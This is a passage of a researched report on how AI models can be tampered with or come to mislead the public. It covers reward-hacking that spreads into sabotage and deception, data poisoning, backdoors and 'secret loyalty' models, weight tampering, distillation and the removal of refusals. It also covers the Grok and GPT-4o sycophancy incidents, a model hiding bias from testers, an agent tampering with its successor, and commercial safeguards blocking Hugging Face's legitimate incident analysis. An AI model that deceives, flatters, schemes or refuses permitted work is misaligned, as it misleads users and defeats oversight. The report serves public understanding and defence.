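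Safety training only partly corrected the model's misbehaviour. After the researchers rewarded it for good behaviour in ordinary chat, the model behaved well in tests that resembled ordinary chat. It still misbehaved on longer tasks that required software tools, a problem that chat tests alone would not have revealed.

When the study's training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but it did not start sabotaging or deceiving elsewhere. This was the study's most surprising result, and it closely matches the result with the computer security class. In both cases, the behavior did not spread when the act was permitted, which suggests that a model learns from what an act implies about whoever does it as well as from the act itself.

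Anthropic trained its model on real tasks, so its experiment is better evidence about commercial training than one that uses a dataset of bad code. But the researchers made cheating far more likely than normal by choosing tasks that were vulnerable to it and describing the cheats to the model. They kept the model inside the company, so it deceived no customers.

### A scale of tampering

Deliberate tampering, like flawed training, can make a model misbehave. Banerjee and Aarne divide such tampering into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage is of little use for deceiving the public because people notice it quickly. In an extreme case described in SC Media's *NVIDIA GPU-run AI models at risk of novel GPUHammer attacks*, University of Toronto researchers changed a single bit of a graphics processor's memory and cut the accuracy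 of image recognition models from 80% to 0.1%.

Subversion leaves the model useful, and Banerjee and Aarne rank its forms by sophistication. The least sophisticated is systematic ideological bias, such as answers that lean towards the Chinese Communist Party whenever it comes up. They consider this the least concerning form because ordinary testing can detect it fairly easily, but they think it could do a lot of harm if officials and citizens all relied on the same biased model.

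A backdoor is harder to find because it affects the model's behavior only when its trigger appears. The trigger can be a particular phrase or a sign of who is asking, such as a style of writing that only government contractors use. An attacker can also require two signs at once, so that the developer's testers are even less likely to activate the backdoor by accident.

At the top of the scale is a model with a secret loyalty, which would look for chances to help the attacker in any situation, without needing a trigger. If asked to summarise a report on the attacker's navy, it might leave out the most damaging paragraph, and if asked who wrote the report, it might mention an old scandal about the author. It would work out for itself what served the attacker and when it was safe to try. Banerjee and Aarne thought that models did not yet have the awareness, intelligence and independence for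 this, but might have them soon. Experimenters have built working backdoors, which are in the middle of the scale, many times, but a model with this kind of secret loyalty is still a forecast.

The same report lists misaligned AI agents as possible attackers, along with governments, insiders and terrorist organisations. An agent that helps prepare training data could in principle use it to tamper with its own successor, even if no human attacker was involved.

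### Poisoned training data

Banerjee and Aarne think the most likely way to subvert a model is to poison its training data. Until recently, one might have hoped that the enormous size of developers' text datasets offered protection. If the effect of poisoned data depended on its share of the dataset, an attacker would need twenty times as much to affect a dataset twenty times as large.

In the best-known experiment on this question, Anthropic researchers needed just 250 malicious documents to put a backdoor into models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (another word for weights), as Banerjee and Aarne relate. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly and colleagues (2025), found that the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. This makes sense if the trigger is rare in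 ordinary text, because the model then learns almost everything about what follows the trigger from the attacker's documents, however much other text it reads.

As a collection of documents grows, random inspection becomes less likely to find a fixed number of poisoned ones. Suppose a developer's staff read 10,000 documents chosen at random from a million, of which 250 are poisoned. They have about a 92% chance of reading at least one poisoned document. If the collection grows to 100 million documents with the same 250 poisoned, the chance falls to about 2.5%, but the poisoned documents affect the model as much as before. The staff would also have to recognise a poisoned document when they saw one.

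The finding is limited as evidence about public trust because the backdoor in the main test made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. Gibberish is easy to measure but would mislead nobody. Teaching a model to lie plausibly and consistently about, say, a vaccine is harder, and 250 documents may not be enough. Models of 13 billion parameters are also small by commercial standards, so Banerjee and Aarne are extrapolating when they take the result to hold for models of any size. They cite a separate study of 24 leading models, in which the larger ones learned malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than the smaller ones.

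In 2025 a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator poisoned a public model by planting text in public code repositories. R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was later trained on that text, and he and others could then use it to get past the model's safety training. According to Banerjee and Aarne, he acted alone. The people who used this backdoor knew about it, however, and it did not deceive the model's other users.

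An attacker who can obtain a model's weights can plant a backdoor without influencing the developer's training. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes two recent demonstrations. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented processor. When the researchers ran the altered model as a programming assistant, the trigger caused it to disclose the project's passwords and keys. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe showed that an attacker can also plant a backdoor in the built-in memory that some newer models use to recall what they have learned. In a controlled experiment, they changed about 0.02% of the model's parameters.

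In both demonstrations, the researchers altered the models themselves. The harm in ProjectDiscovery's case was theft, and the only false belief involved was that the assistant was safe. The demonstrations are relevant to public deception because the same kind of alteration could change what a model says about an election. A newspaper or town council that downloads a free model from somewhere other than its developer would have little chance of noticing the change. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn, in guidance reported by Help Net Security, that changes to a model can weaken its protections without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks. The council's staff would try the model on a few typical questions, find that it answered them well and put it on the website.

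### Altering a model while it runs

An organisation can check that the model file it has downloaded is identical to the one the developer published. In October 2026, the American security company Eclypsium released research on what can happen after that check. To answer questions, a computer copies the model's weights from the file into its working memory. International Business Times' *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds* (2026) quotes a warning in the company's report about an "integrity gap" between the verified file and the copy in memory that produces the answers. Someone who can write to that memory can change the model without altering the file, so a later check of the file would not detect this.

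Eclypsium altered model weights on a computing platform made by Nvidia. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News, describes two of the results. In one test, a model put a far higher probability on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan than before its weights were altered. In another, a model told a user who asked about chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The alteration took less than a minute, and nothing on the user's screen would have revealed it.

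The tampering in this experiment produced false answers that could hurt someone or mislead an official, whereas the 250 poisoned documents produced gibberish. But the researchers asked the questions themselves, so no patient stayed at home because of the answers. Two answers are also too few to show how reliably an attacker could choose what a model says, or whether its other answers would stay normal enough to avoid suspicion.

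According to Scripps News, an attacker generally has to reach one of the auxiliary computers that help to run or manage the servers first, and the operator must have left certain protections switched off. Nvidia said that strong memory protection blocks the attack and that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry. Two independent hardware specialists who read the findings for CNN thought them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said that the attacks were basically the same as other known attacks on computer memory. This similarity makes the research easier to believe, but it also suggests that the danger is not new. The outside opinions are more valuable because Eclypsium offers tools for protecting hardware and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

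A government might still realistically gain this kind of access. Eclypsium thinks China, Russia and the United States could all carry out such an attack on a chosen target. In the summer of 2026, another researcher, HD Moore, disclosed several weaknesses in server management computers that would provide a way in. The damage would also be unusually hard to investigate, because a large AI service runs many copies of its model and an attacker might alter only some of them. If a user complained about a dangerous answer, the developer might ask the same question on an unaltered machine, get a sensible reply and conclude that the user was mistaken or lying.

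### Why a slight bias can be easier to find than a rare lie

Banerjee and Aarne worry least about a model that is biased all the time, because testers can add up many small signs of bias. Suppose that a fair assistant would favour each of two parties in half of its answers to evenly balanced questions, and that a tampered one favours the attacker's party 55% of the time. A voter who asks ten questions could not tell the two apart, but a tester who asks 1,000 would expect the tampered assistant to favour the attacker's party in about 550 answers. A fair assistant would favour that party so often in fewer than one in 1,000 tests.

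Tests can easily miss rare deception. If testers ask a model 10,000 questions and get no false answers, they can be fairly confident that it lies in fewer than about three conversations in 10,000. On a service that handles ten million conversations a day, that would still allow 3,000 lies a day. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the model lies only when it sees a secret phrase, testers could ask a million questions without using the phrase and learn nothing about how the model responds to it.

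The results from *Moloch's Bargain* show the same difficulty on a small scale. More than 1,000 texts were plenty to show that Qwen had begun to invent figures in its social media posts, where the rate of invention rose by three percentage points, but too few to show whether Llama had become more dishonest in its sales pitches, where the measured rate of dishonesty rose by a third of a point.

Finding a bias can also be hard. Testers need an agreed standard for a fair answer, which is hard to establish in politics, and they have to ask about the right subject. A model biased only about a single mayor would pass a general test of political balance. Banerjee and Aarne add that a scheming model could hide its bias from its examiners and show it only to the public.

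An attacker who keeps a backdoor hidden by having it work in only a handful of conversations can mislead only a handful of people. That may be enough if one of them is a minister, but not to change the result of an election. To move public opinion, an attacker would normally have to mislead people often enough for testers to notice. The exception is a trigger that is rare during testing and common later, such as the name of a candidate who has not yet announced that she is running. A model with that trigger could pass every test before the announcement and then mislead millions of voters.

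## Case reports: stolen, copied and unguarded models

People have leaked the weights of two well-known models, broken into AI companies' internal systems and, according to US companies and agencies, copied the behaviour of commercial models on an enormous scale. But no one has publicly confirmed the theft of weights from a leading closed model, meaning one whose developer keeps the weights to itself. The nearest evidence of what such a thief could do comes from open-weight models, which at least one Russian propaganda network already runs for itself.

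### Leaked weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a public download link on the web forum 4chan. The leak removed few safeguards, since LLaMA was a raw text predictor that Meta had not trained to refuse requests. Meta lost control over who could have the model, but in July it chose to let almost anyone download the successor, Llama 2.

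The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. An anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and people who tried it noticed that it answered much like Mistral's. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model. The customer already had a copy, so the leaker didn't need to break into Mistral. For a few days people ran a capable model without knowing who had made it. That did no known harm, but anyone spreading a tampered model would depend on the same willingness to run a model of unknown origin.

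Neither stolen model was the strongest of its day, and nobody has publicly traced a major deception campaign to either leak.

The public record on the leading closed models includes break-ins and espionage but no confirmed theft of weights. A Reuters investigation from autumn 2026, carried by The Indian Express, describes the security failures at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic but no such theft. This is only weak evidence that the weights are safe, because a government that had stolen a model would want to keep the theft secret, and the company might not know about it or might prefer not to announce it.

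### Secrets and access

On 13 October 2026 the US government announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors say he hid a recorder, concealed in toilet paper, in a conference room that executives used. A court filing also alleges that he used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, and that a Saudi royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. Police arrested him days before a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026).

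If the allegations are true, the engineer was after conversations rather than weights. The other cases that Reuters describes also involve information about models:

- In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI says the intruder reached only internal chat channels that were open to the whole company.
- In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about its AI technology on behalf of China.
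- In July 2026 researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. They say they reached some internal systems, including the store that holds most of OpenAI's code.
- In late October another security company, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked Anthropic and reached channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic user records.

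The Hacktron break-in is the most worrying of these cases for public deception, even though OpenAI says its main code store does not contain model weights. Someone who could change a company's code might be able to tamper with the model that customers use. But changing code unnoticed is much harder than reading it, and Reuters reports no tampering.

Some attackers use a model that somebody else is paying for instead of stealing its weights. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and received more than 127,000 outside requests, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*. Most came from people looking for exposed models or trying stolen access keys. One group sent the decoy full instructions for an automated hacker, telling it to find more computers to attack, steal data and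 install software that earns cryptocurrency.

Symantec did not report any attempt to produce propaganda. Hijacking would suit a propagandist in some ways, since the victim pays the bill and any ban applies to the victim's account. But the access lasts only until the victim notices, and a commercial model still has its safeguards.

### Copying a model by questioning it

Distillation trains a model on a very large number of another model's answers, so it requires no break-in or leak. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller models and published their weights.

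In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying its Claude models against its wishes by collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers who run thousands of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

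The US government made broader accusations on 8 September, when the NSA, the country's electronic intelligence agency, published a joint advisory with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The advisory named those three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies wrote that distillation was central to these companies' strategy, and that China's leaders tacitly encouraged the practice without directing it. The US and China were about to hold talks on AI security, and Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* suggests that these talks explain the advisory's timing.

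In its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic says it observed more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July. This is the largest single figure, about nine times the total in the company's February disclosure.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract "protected reasoning", the working a model does before it answers, which OpenAI hides from customers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users, sent in bursts on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI linked a core group to people associated with Moonshot, but did not say how many attempts succeeded.

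Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander". Outsiders can't easily check the claims, because the accusers hold the records and compete with the accused. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. Anthropic gave more detail, including account data that it says matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data that would establish the claims.

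Most of the alleged copying concerned programming and reasoning, which have little to do with public deception. DeepSeek's much smaller campaign is more relevant. Anthropic says it included requests for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. Someone who asks about a jailed dissident and gets a pleasant answer about legal reform could easily come away with a false picture, even if everything in the answer is true.

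Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of secretly passing some of its customers' requests to Claude and saving the answers for training. Tom's Hardware reports almost 300,000 such requests in ten days. If this is right, many people who thought they were talking to Kimi were talking to Claude, and some of their private information went to Anthropic. These customers would have been deceived about where the answers came from, though there is no suggestion that the answers were false.

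### Why abilities may transfer better than safeguards

In February Anthropic wrote that distilled models were unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, and by September it said outright that the safeguards do not transfer. A distilled model learns from the collected answers, which may include few refusals. If a company gathers a million exchanges about programming and Claude refuses one request in 10,000, the new model has 999,900 helpful answers to learn from and only 100 refusals, which the company can delete.

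But nearly all the answers contain reasoning, so the new model gets a lot of practice at it. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help someone gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about either subject.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, extended the argument to truthfulness. He said in April that distillation can remove guardrails that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking," according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That is plausible if the new developer wants slanted answers, but distillation does not itself make a model dishonest. A model trained on another model's careful answers might also learn to answer somewhat carefully, and its developer can add safety training. To find out whether a distilled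 model misleads people more often than the original, researchers would have to ask both the same questions about news, health and politics and check the answers.

### Whether distillation is theft

US officials and companies often call these campaigns theft, a word that fits only partly. The original developer still has its weights, and the copier has only the answers the service returned. The accusations mainly concern breaches of service agreements, as International Business Times UK notes, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI's agreement, for example, generally forbids customers from using its outputs to develop competing models.

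Distillation is also common. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers the joint advisory, in which the agencies accept that the technique has legitimate uses but object to its covert use at industrial scale. Fortune (2026) asked where wrongdoing ends and standard industry practice begins. The American companies are in an awkward position because artists, authors and news organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

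The strongest reason to call the copying theft is how the copiers got access. Anthropic says the resellers opened accounts with stolen credit cards and used access keys belonging to legitimate customers. If so, someone committed theft in the ordinary sense, whether or not training on the answers also counts as theft.

### Open-weight models as a stand-in for stolen ones

A thief would probably want to remove a stolen model's refusals, and experience with open-weight models suggests this would not take long. The Insider, a Russian news site, reported that the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tested this on Meta's Llama 3.3. Journalists with no special hardware used a free tool to remove the model's restrictions in under ten minutes, and the altered model answered questions about poison that the original had refused. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code for stealing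 credit card data.

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the usual name for versions with their refusals removed. The developer of the tool that the Financial Times used told the newspaper that people had made over 3,500 models with it and downloaded them more than 13 million times. Both figures are his own, and there may be fewer users than downloads because one person might download dozens of models or the same one repeatedly.

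These numbers are a poor measure of deception. A model without refusals complies with more requests, but that does not make it more likely to lie to its user. People might use one to write violent fiction or test a company's defences. A propagandist may not need one, because an ordinary assistant will often write a news article about an invented event if the request looks harmless. For a propagandist, the main attraction of a model without refusals may be that no company can see the requests or close the account.

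The security company Recorded Future reported in September 2025 that CopyCop, a Russian influence network, was generating articles with its own modified versions of Meta's Llama 3 instead of relying on Western AI companies' services. The company counted more than 300 websites that CopyCop had set up that year. Many posed as local news outlets in countries such as the United States, France and Canada, and some posed as a fact-checking organisation.

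In its 2024 reports, Recorded Future found that most of CopyCop's AI-written articles got little attention on social media, while targeted stories that people had produced did better. By 2025 it judged that the network's targeted stories regularly drew high engagement when pro-Russian influencers promoted them, and that some had entered mainstream political debate. The language model seems to have been most useful for filling hundreds of websites with enough ordinary-looking news to make them seem real. The stories that spread depended on influencers with existing audiences, which a better model would not have provided.

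Engagement does not measure how many people believed a story or whether they came to trust real newspapers less. But CopyCop shows that a propaganda operation can run modified models itself and reach a real audience without stealing anything.

### What theft would add

If free models can already do this much, a stolen one would have to offer something more, such as greater capability or a better imitation of a service that people trust. The main ways of getting a model compare as follows.

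| Source of the model | How close it is to a leading service | Who can see or stop its use |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked account | Identical | The provider and the account's owner |
| Distilled copy | Similar in the skills its maker copied | Its new developer, unless it publishes the weights |
| Open-weight model | Usually months behind | Nobody but the person running it |
| Stolen weights | Identical until the thief alters them | Nobody but the thief |

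A stolen closed model may outperform freely available models for only a short time. According to The Insider's account of the Financial Times report, open models trail the leading closed ones by 6 to 12 months. Moonshot says that Kimi K3, whose weights are public, trails the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though it claims that K3 beats some closed models at rebuilding software from scratch. By that estimate, someone who stole a leading closed model on the day of its release would have a lead of 6 to 12 months over open models, while someone who stole it six months later would have six months at most, and perhaps no lead at all.

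This would be little help to an operation like CopyCop, which mainly struggles to find readers. It might matter more for work that open models can't yet do well, such as keeping hundreds of false identities consistent for months. The public gap also leaves out models that developers have not released or have restricted to selected customers. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts to distil its Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview models, which the general public can't use. Stealing such a model's weights could give a thief a considerably longer lead.

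The second advantage of a stolen model is that it can imitate the real service closely. A thief could run it on a website that looks like the real one and change only its answers about a war or an election. Customers who compared it with the genuine assistant on everyday questions would find the same style, knowledge and mistakes. An open-weight model with a copied logo would probably fool most people too, but a suspicious journalist might detect the fake.

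Even this does not strictly require theft. The resellers that Anthropic describes already stand between Claude and many of its users, and a dishonest one could pass on genuine answers most of the time and change the rest. If Anthropic is right, Moonshot's customers did not know that another company's model was answering them. A developer that discovers a reseller can cut off its supply of genuine answers, but it cannot do this to a thief who holds the weights.

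Theft therefore seems to add less to the risk of public deception than one might expect from the value of the weights. A government would have better reasons than propaganda to steal a leading model, such as hacking or weapons research, but might use it for propaganda once it had it. Theft would matter much more if the gap between closed and open models grew, or if the public came to rely on one or two assistants for most of its information.

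### The case for open weights

Open-weight models already give propagandists much of what a stolen model would, which is a possible reason for developers to stop publishing weights. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued against a ban in a July 2026 letter. They accepted that open models carry real risks, but said they make advanced AI more widely available and let outsiders find and fix weaknesses. They also argued that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'.

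When AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems that month, its staff wanted to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading commercial models, but the safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, so none of the stolen passwords in the log had to leave the company. They finished in hours what would usually take days. Less than two months later, the US agencies accused Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.2, of illicit distillation.

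The same independence could help institutions that the public relies on. A newspaper that runs an open model itself can keep using the version it has tested, because the developer can't change it. But the newspaper has to get an unaltered copy and protect it, which a small newsroom may find harder than paying for a commercial service.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed with the letter and thought it at least as likely that open weights would make safeguards harder to develop. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and NVIDIA sells chips to people who want to run their own. Closed services have a clear advantage against deception because the developer can see how people misuse them and ban the accounts. That helps less against a network like CopyCop, which has already moved to models it runs itself. Withholding the next generation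 of weights could stop such networks from getting better models for free, but they would keep the ones they already have.

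## Observation: AI systems that misled people or acted without permission

Chatbots with millions of users have sometimes behaved in ways their developers say they never intended. In 2026, AI agents also went beyond what their testers had planned and acted against real people and companies. Nobody staged these events, so they are better evidence than laboratory experiments that such failures can happen in the real world. But nobody surveyed the people affected before and after, so it is mostly unknown how much the failures changed people's beliefs or trust.

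### Grok in May and July 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which answers users in public on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 Grok spent a few hours bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

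xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation. It said that somebody had altered the prompt at about 3:15 that morning to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the change had bypassed the company's usual review. xAI reversed it and promised new checks on what its employees could alter. It also published its system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. As The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out, xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier incident in February too.

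If xAI's account is right, the Grok incident is the closest public case to tampering with a live service. Someone, apparently inside the company, gave Grok an instruction that changed what it told the public under xAI's name. Users noticed because Grok kept bringing up South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects such as baseball. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, the answers would have looked like Grok's ordinary opinion and might have continued for weeks.

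*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that over the 4 July weekend xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI removed the instruction the same day.

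Three days later xAI apologised and gave a different cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed an update containing old code that had made Grok susceptible to posts by X users, including extremists. The company said the fault was independent of the underlying language model and lasted 16 hours, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* puts the start at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, so the faulty code would have run until about 3 pm the next day.

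Publishing the prompts after the May episode helped a little, because reporters could read the new instruction for themselves in July, but they could not check the explanation about old code this way.

### A changed instruction or a fault in the model

Musk himself cast some doubt on the claim that the language model was not to blame. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the underlying trained model. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that Grok's output did not surprise him because such models first learn from unfiltered online text.

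Both explanations could be partly right. An instruction can only bring out what a model can already produce, and a model with different training might have responded to the same instruction by merely being a bit blunter about politics. To separate the two causes, investigators could run Grok with and without the instruction, then give the instruction to a different model. If only Grok praised Hitler, and only with the instruction, then both its training and the instruction contributed.

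A company can delete a bad instruction in minutes, and the next conversation starts without it. But a fault in the weights remains until the company retrains the model or goes back to an earlier version.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so much that it endorsed their bad ideas and encouraged their anger. On the night of 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version of the model.

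OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. Its automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

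This was a misaligned model in wide public use. The episode fits the laboratory finding that training a model to win approval can make it less honest. Flattery may be harder to notice than Grok's outbursts, because each user sees only their own conversation and has little reason to complain if, for example, the chatbot calls their business plan brilliant.

### How often ordinary chatbots get the news wrong

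Ordinary chatbots give many false answers, so a false answer alone is not a sign that anything has happened to a model. One of the largest checks of chatbot answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions.

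They found at least one significant fault in 45% of the answers. This often-quoted figure includes faults other than falsehoods. The most common was poor sourcing, including giving no source at all, which affected 31% of answers. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini had significant faults in 76% of its answers, and without it the overall figure would have been about 34%.

Some of the errors were basic. Weeks after Pope Francis died, three of the assistants named him as the current pope. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Perplexity invented two quotations about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham and altered a third. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from one of the broadcaster's satirical programmes as news. An error like this could reduce trust in Radio France even though its journalists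 had done nothing wrong.

The journalists asked each assistant to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, which probably made sourcing faults more common than in everyday use. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they compete with AI assistants for audiences and want regulators to act. But they published detailed examples, and biased marking can't easily explain errors such as naming the wrong pope.

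The study was a larger repeat of one the BBC had carried out about six months earlier. Among the BBC's answers alone, the share with a significant fault fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The improvement is a bit more impressive because the first round had used paid versions of most of the assistants. EBU (2025) said in October that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), an account of an EBU event in July 2026, still gives the October 2025 figures.

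Newer chatbots do much better on some questions. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six of them over two weeks in February 2026 with 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC news. Four chatbots got more than 90% right. GPT-5 scored 85%, and the older GPT-4o mini scored 69%. These scores somewhat overstate how well the chatbots answer news questions, because accuracy fell by 16 to 17% on average when the researchers removed the answer options in a one-day check, and because BBC reports are unusually easy to find online.

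The same study found a weakness that a propagandist could exploit. When the researchers added a small false premise to the question, chatbots that had scored 88 to 96% scored only 19 to 70%. The most vulnerable one accepted the false premise 64% of the time. People who have heard a rumour ask questions this way. For example, someone who asks why a minister resigned may get a plausible reason even if the minister is still in office.

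Suzgun and colleagues also found that the chatbots relied on noticeably different websites for the same events. This makes the chatbots less likely to make the same mistakes, which slightly helps anyone who checks one company's chatbot against another's.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, finds higher error rates because it asks chatbots about false claims that are already circulating. According to The Decoder, the share of responses in which ten leading chatbots repeated such a claim rose from 18% to 35% between August 2024 and August 2025. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes this as a doubling, which is true but makes the chatbots look worse than they were, because over the same year they went from declining 31% of the questions to declining none. Among the questions they answered, the rate of repetition rose from about 26% to 35%.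 The chatbots also corrected more of the false claims than before, because they no longer declined to answer.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

Some of the false claims that NewsGuard tests come from Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites that republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, argues that the network aims to get its claims into AI models rather than to reach human readers, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". In March 2025, NewsGuard, where Sadeghi is an editor, asked ten chatbots about false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims as fact a third of the time, often citing Pravda articles.

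Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small study published later in 2025. Only about 5% of the chatbot answers they collected repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, in most cases with a warning that the claim was disputed or unverified. They concluded that chatbots cite such sites mainly when little else is available on a subject, a gap researchers call a data void.

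The two sides disagree less than it appears from their figures. Sadeghi also thinks the problem occurs in data voids, and says that chatbots do well on events that many outlets have covered, such as the massacre in Bucha, Ukraine. Much of the difference between 33% and 5% probably comes from the choice of questions, since researchers will get a high figure if they pick claims that hardly anyone except Pravda has written about.

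One of Sadeghi's examples fits both explanations. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a Danish pilot called Jepp Hansen had died in a missile strike while training Ukrainian forces. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. Propagandists had created a gap in the web's coverage by inventing him. Reliable outlets had written nothing about him, so searches found mostly the false story, and chatbots from Meta and You.com repeated it.

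It would be more useful to know whether the models learned the false claims in training or only find them when they search the web. Researchers could test this by turning off search and asking again. If a model still described the pilot's death, it would have learned the story in training, and blocking websites would not remove it.

The available evidence suggests that chatbots pick up these false claims mostly through web search. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that some chatbots corrected a false answer within days, often citing Full Fact's articles. Developers rarely retrain a model that quickly, so these chatbots had probably found a better page. Others kept giving the wrong answer. In May 2025, NewsGuard found that some chatbots had stopped citing the Pravda network but were repeating the same stories from other propaganda sites, so blocking one network does little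 to stop them. NewsGuard sells data on false claims to AI companies, so it has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

More recent tests are mixed:

- In August 2026 NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) put 30 questions based on recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to popular chatbots and search engines, with help from NewsGuard. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but some of the AI summaries above search results deserved more caution.
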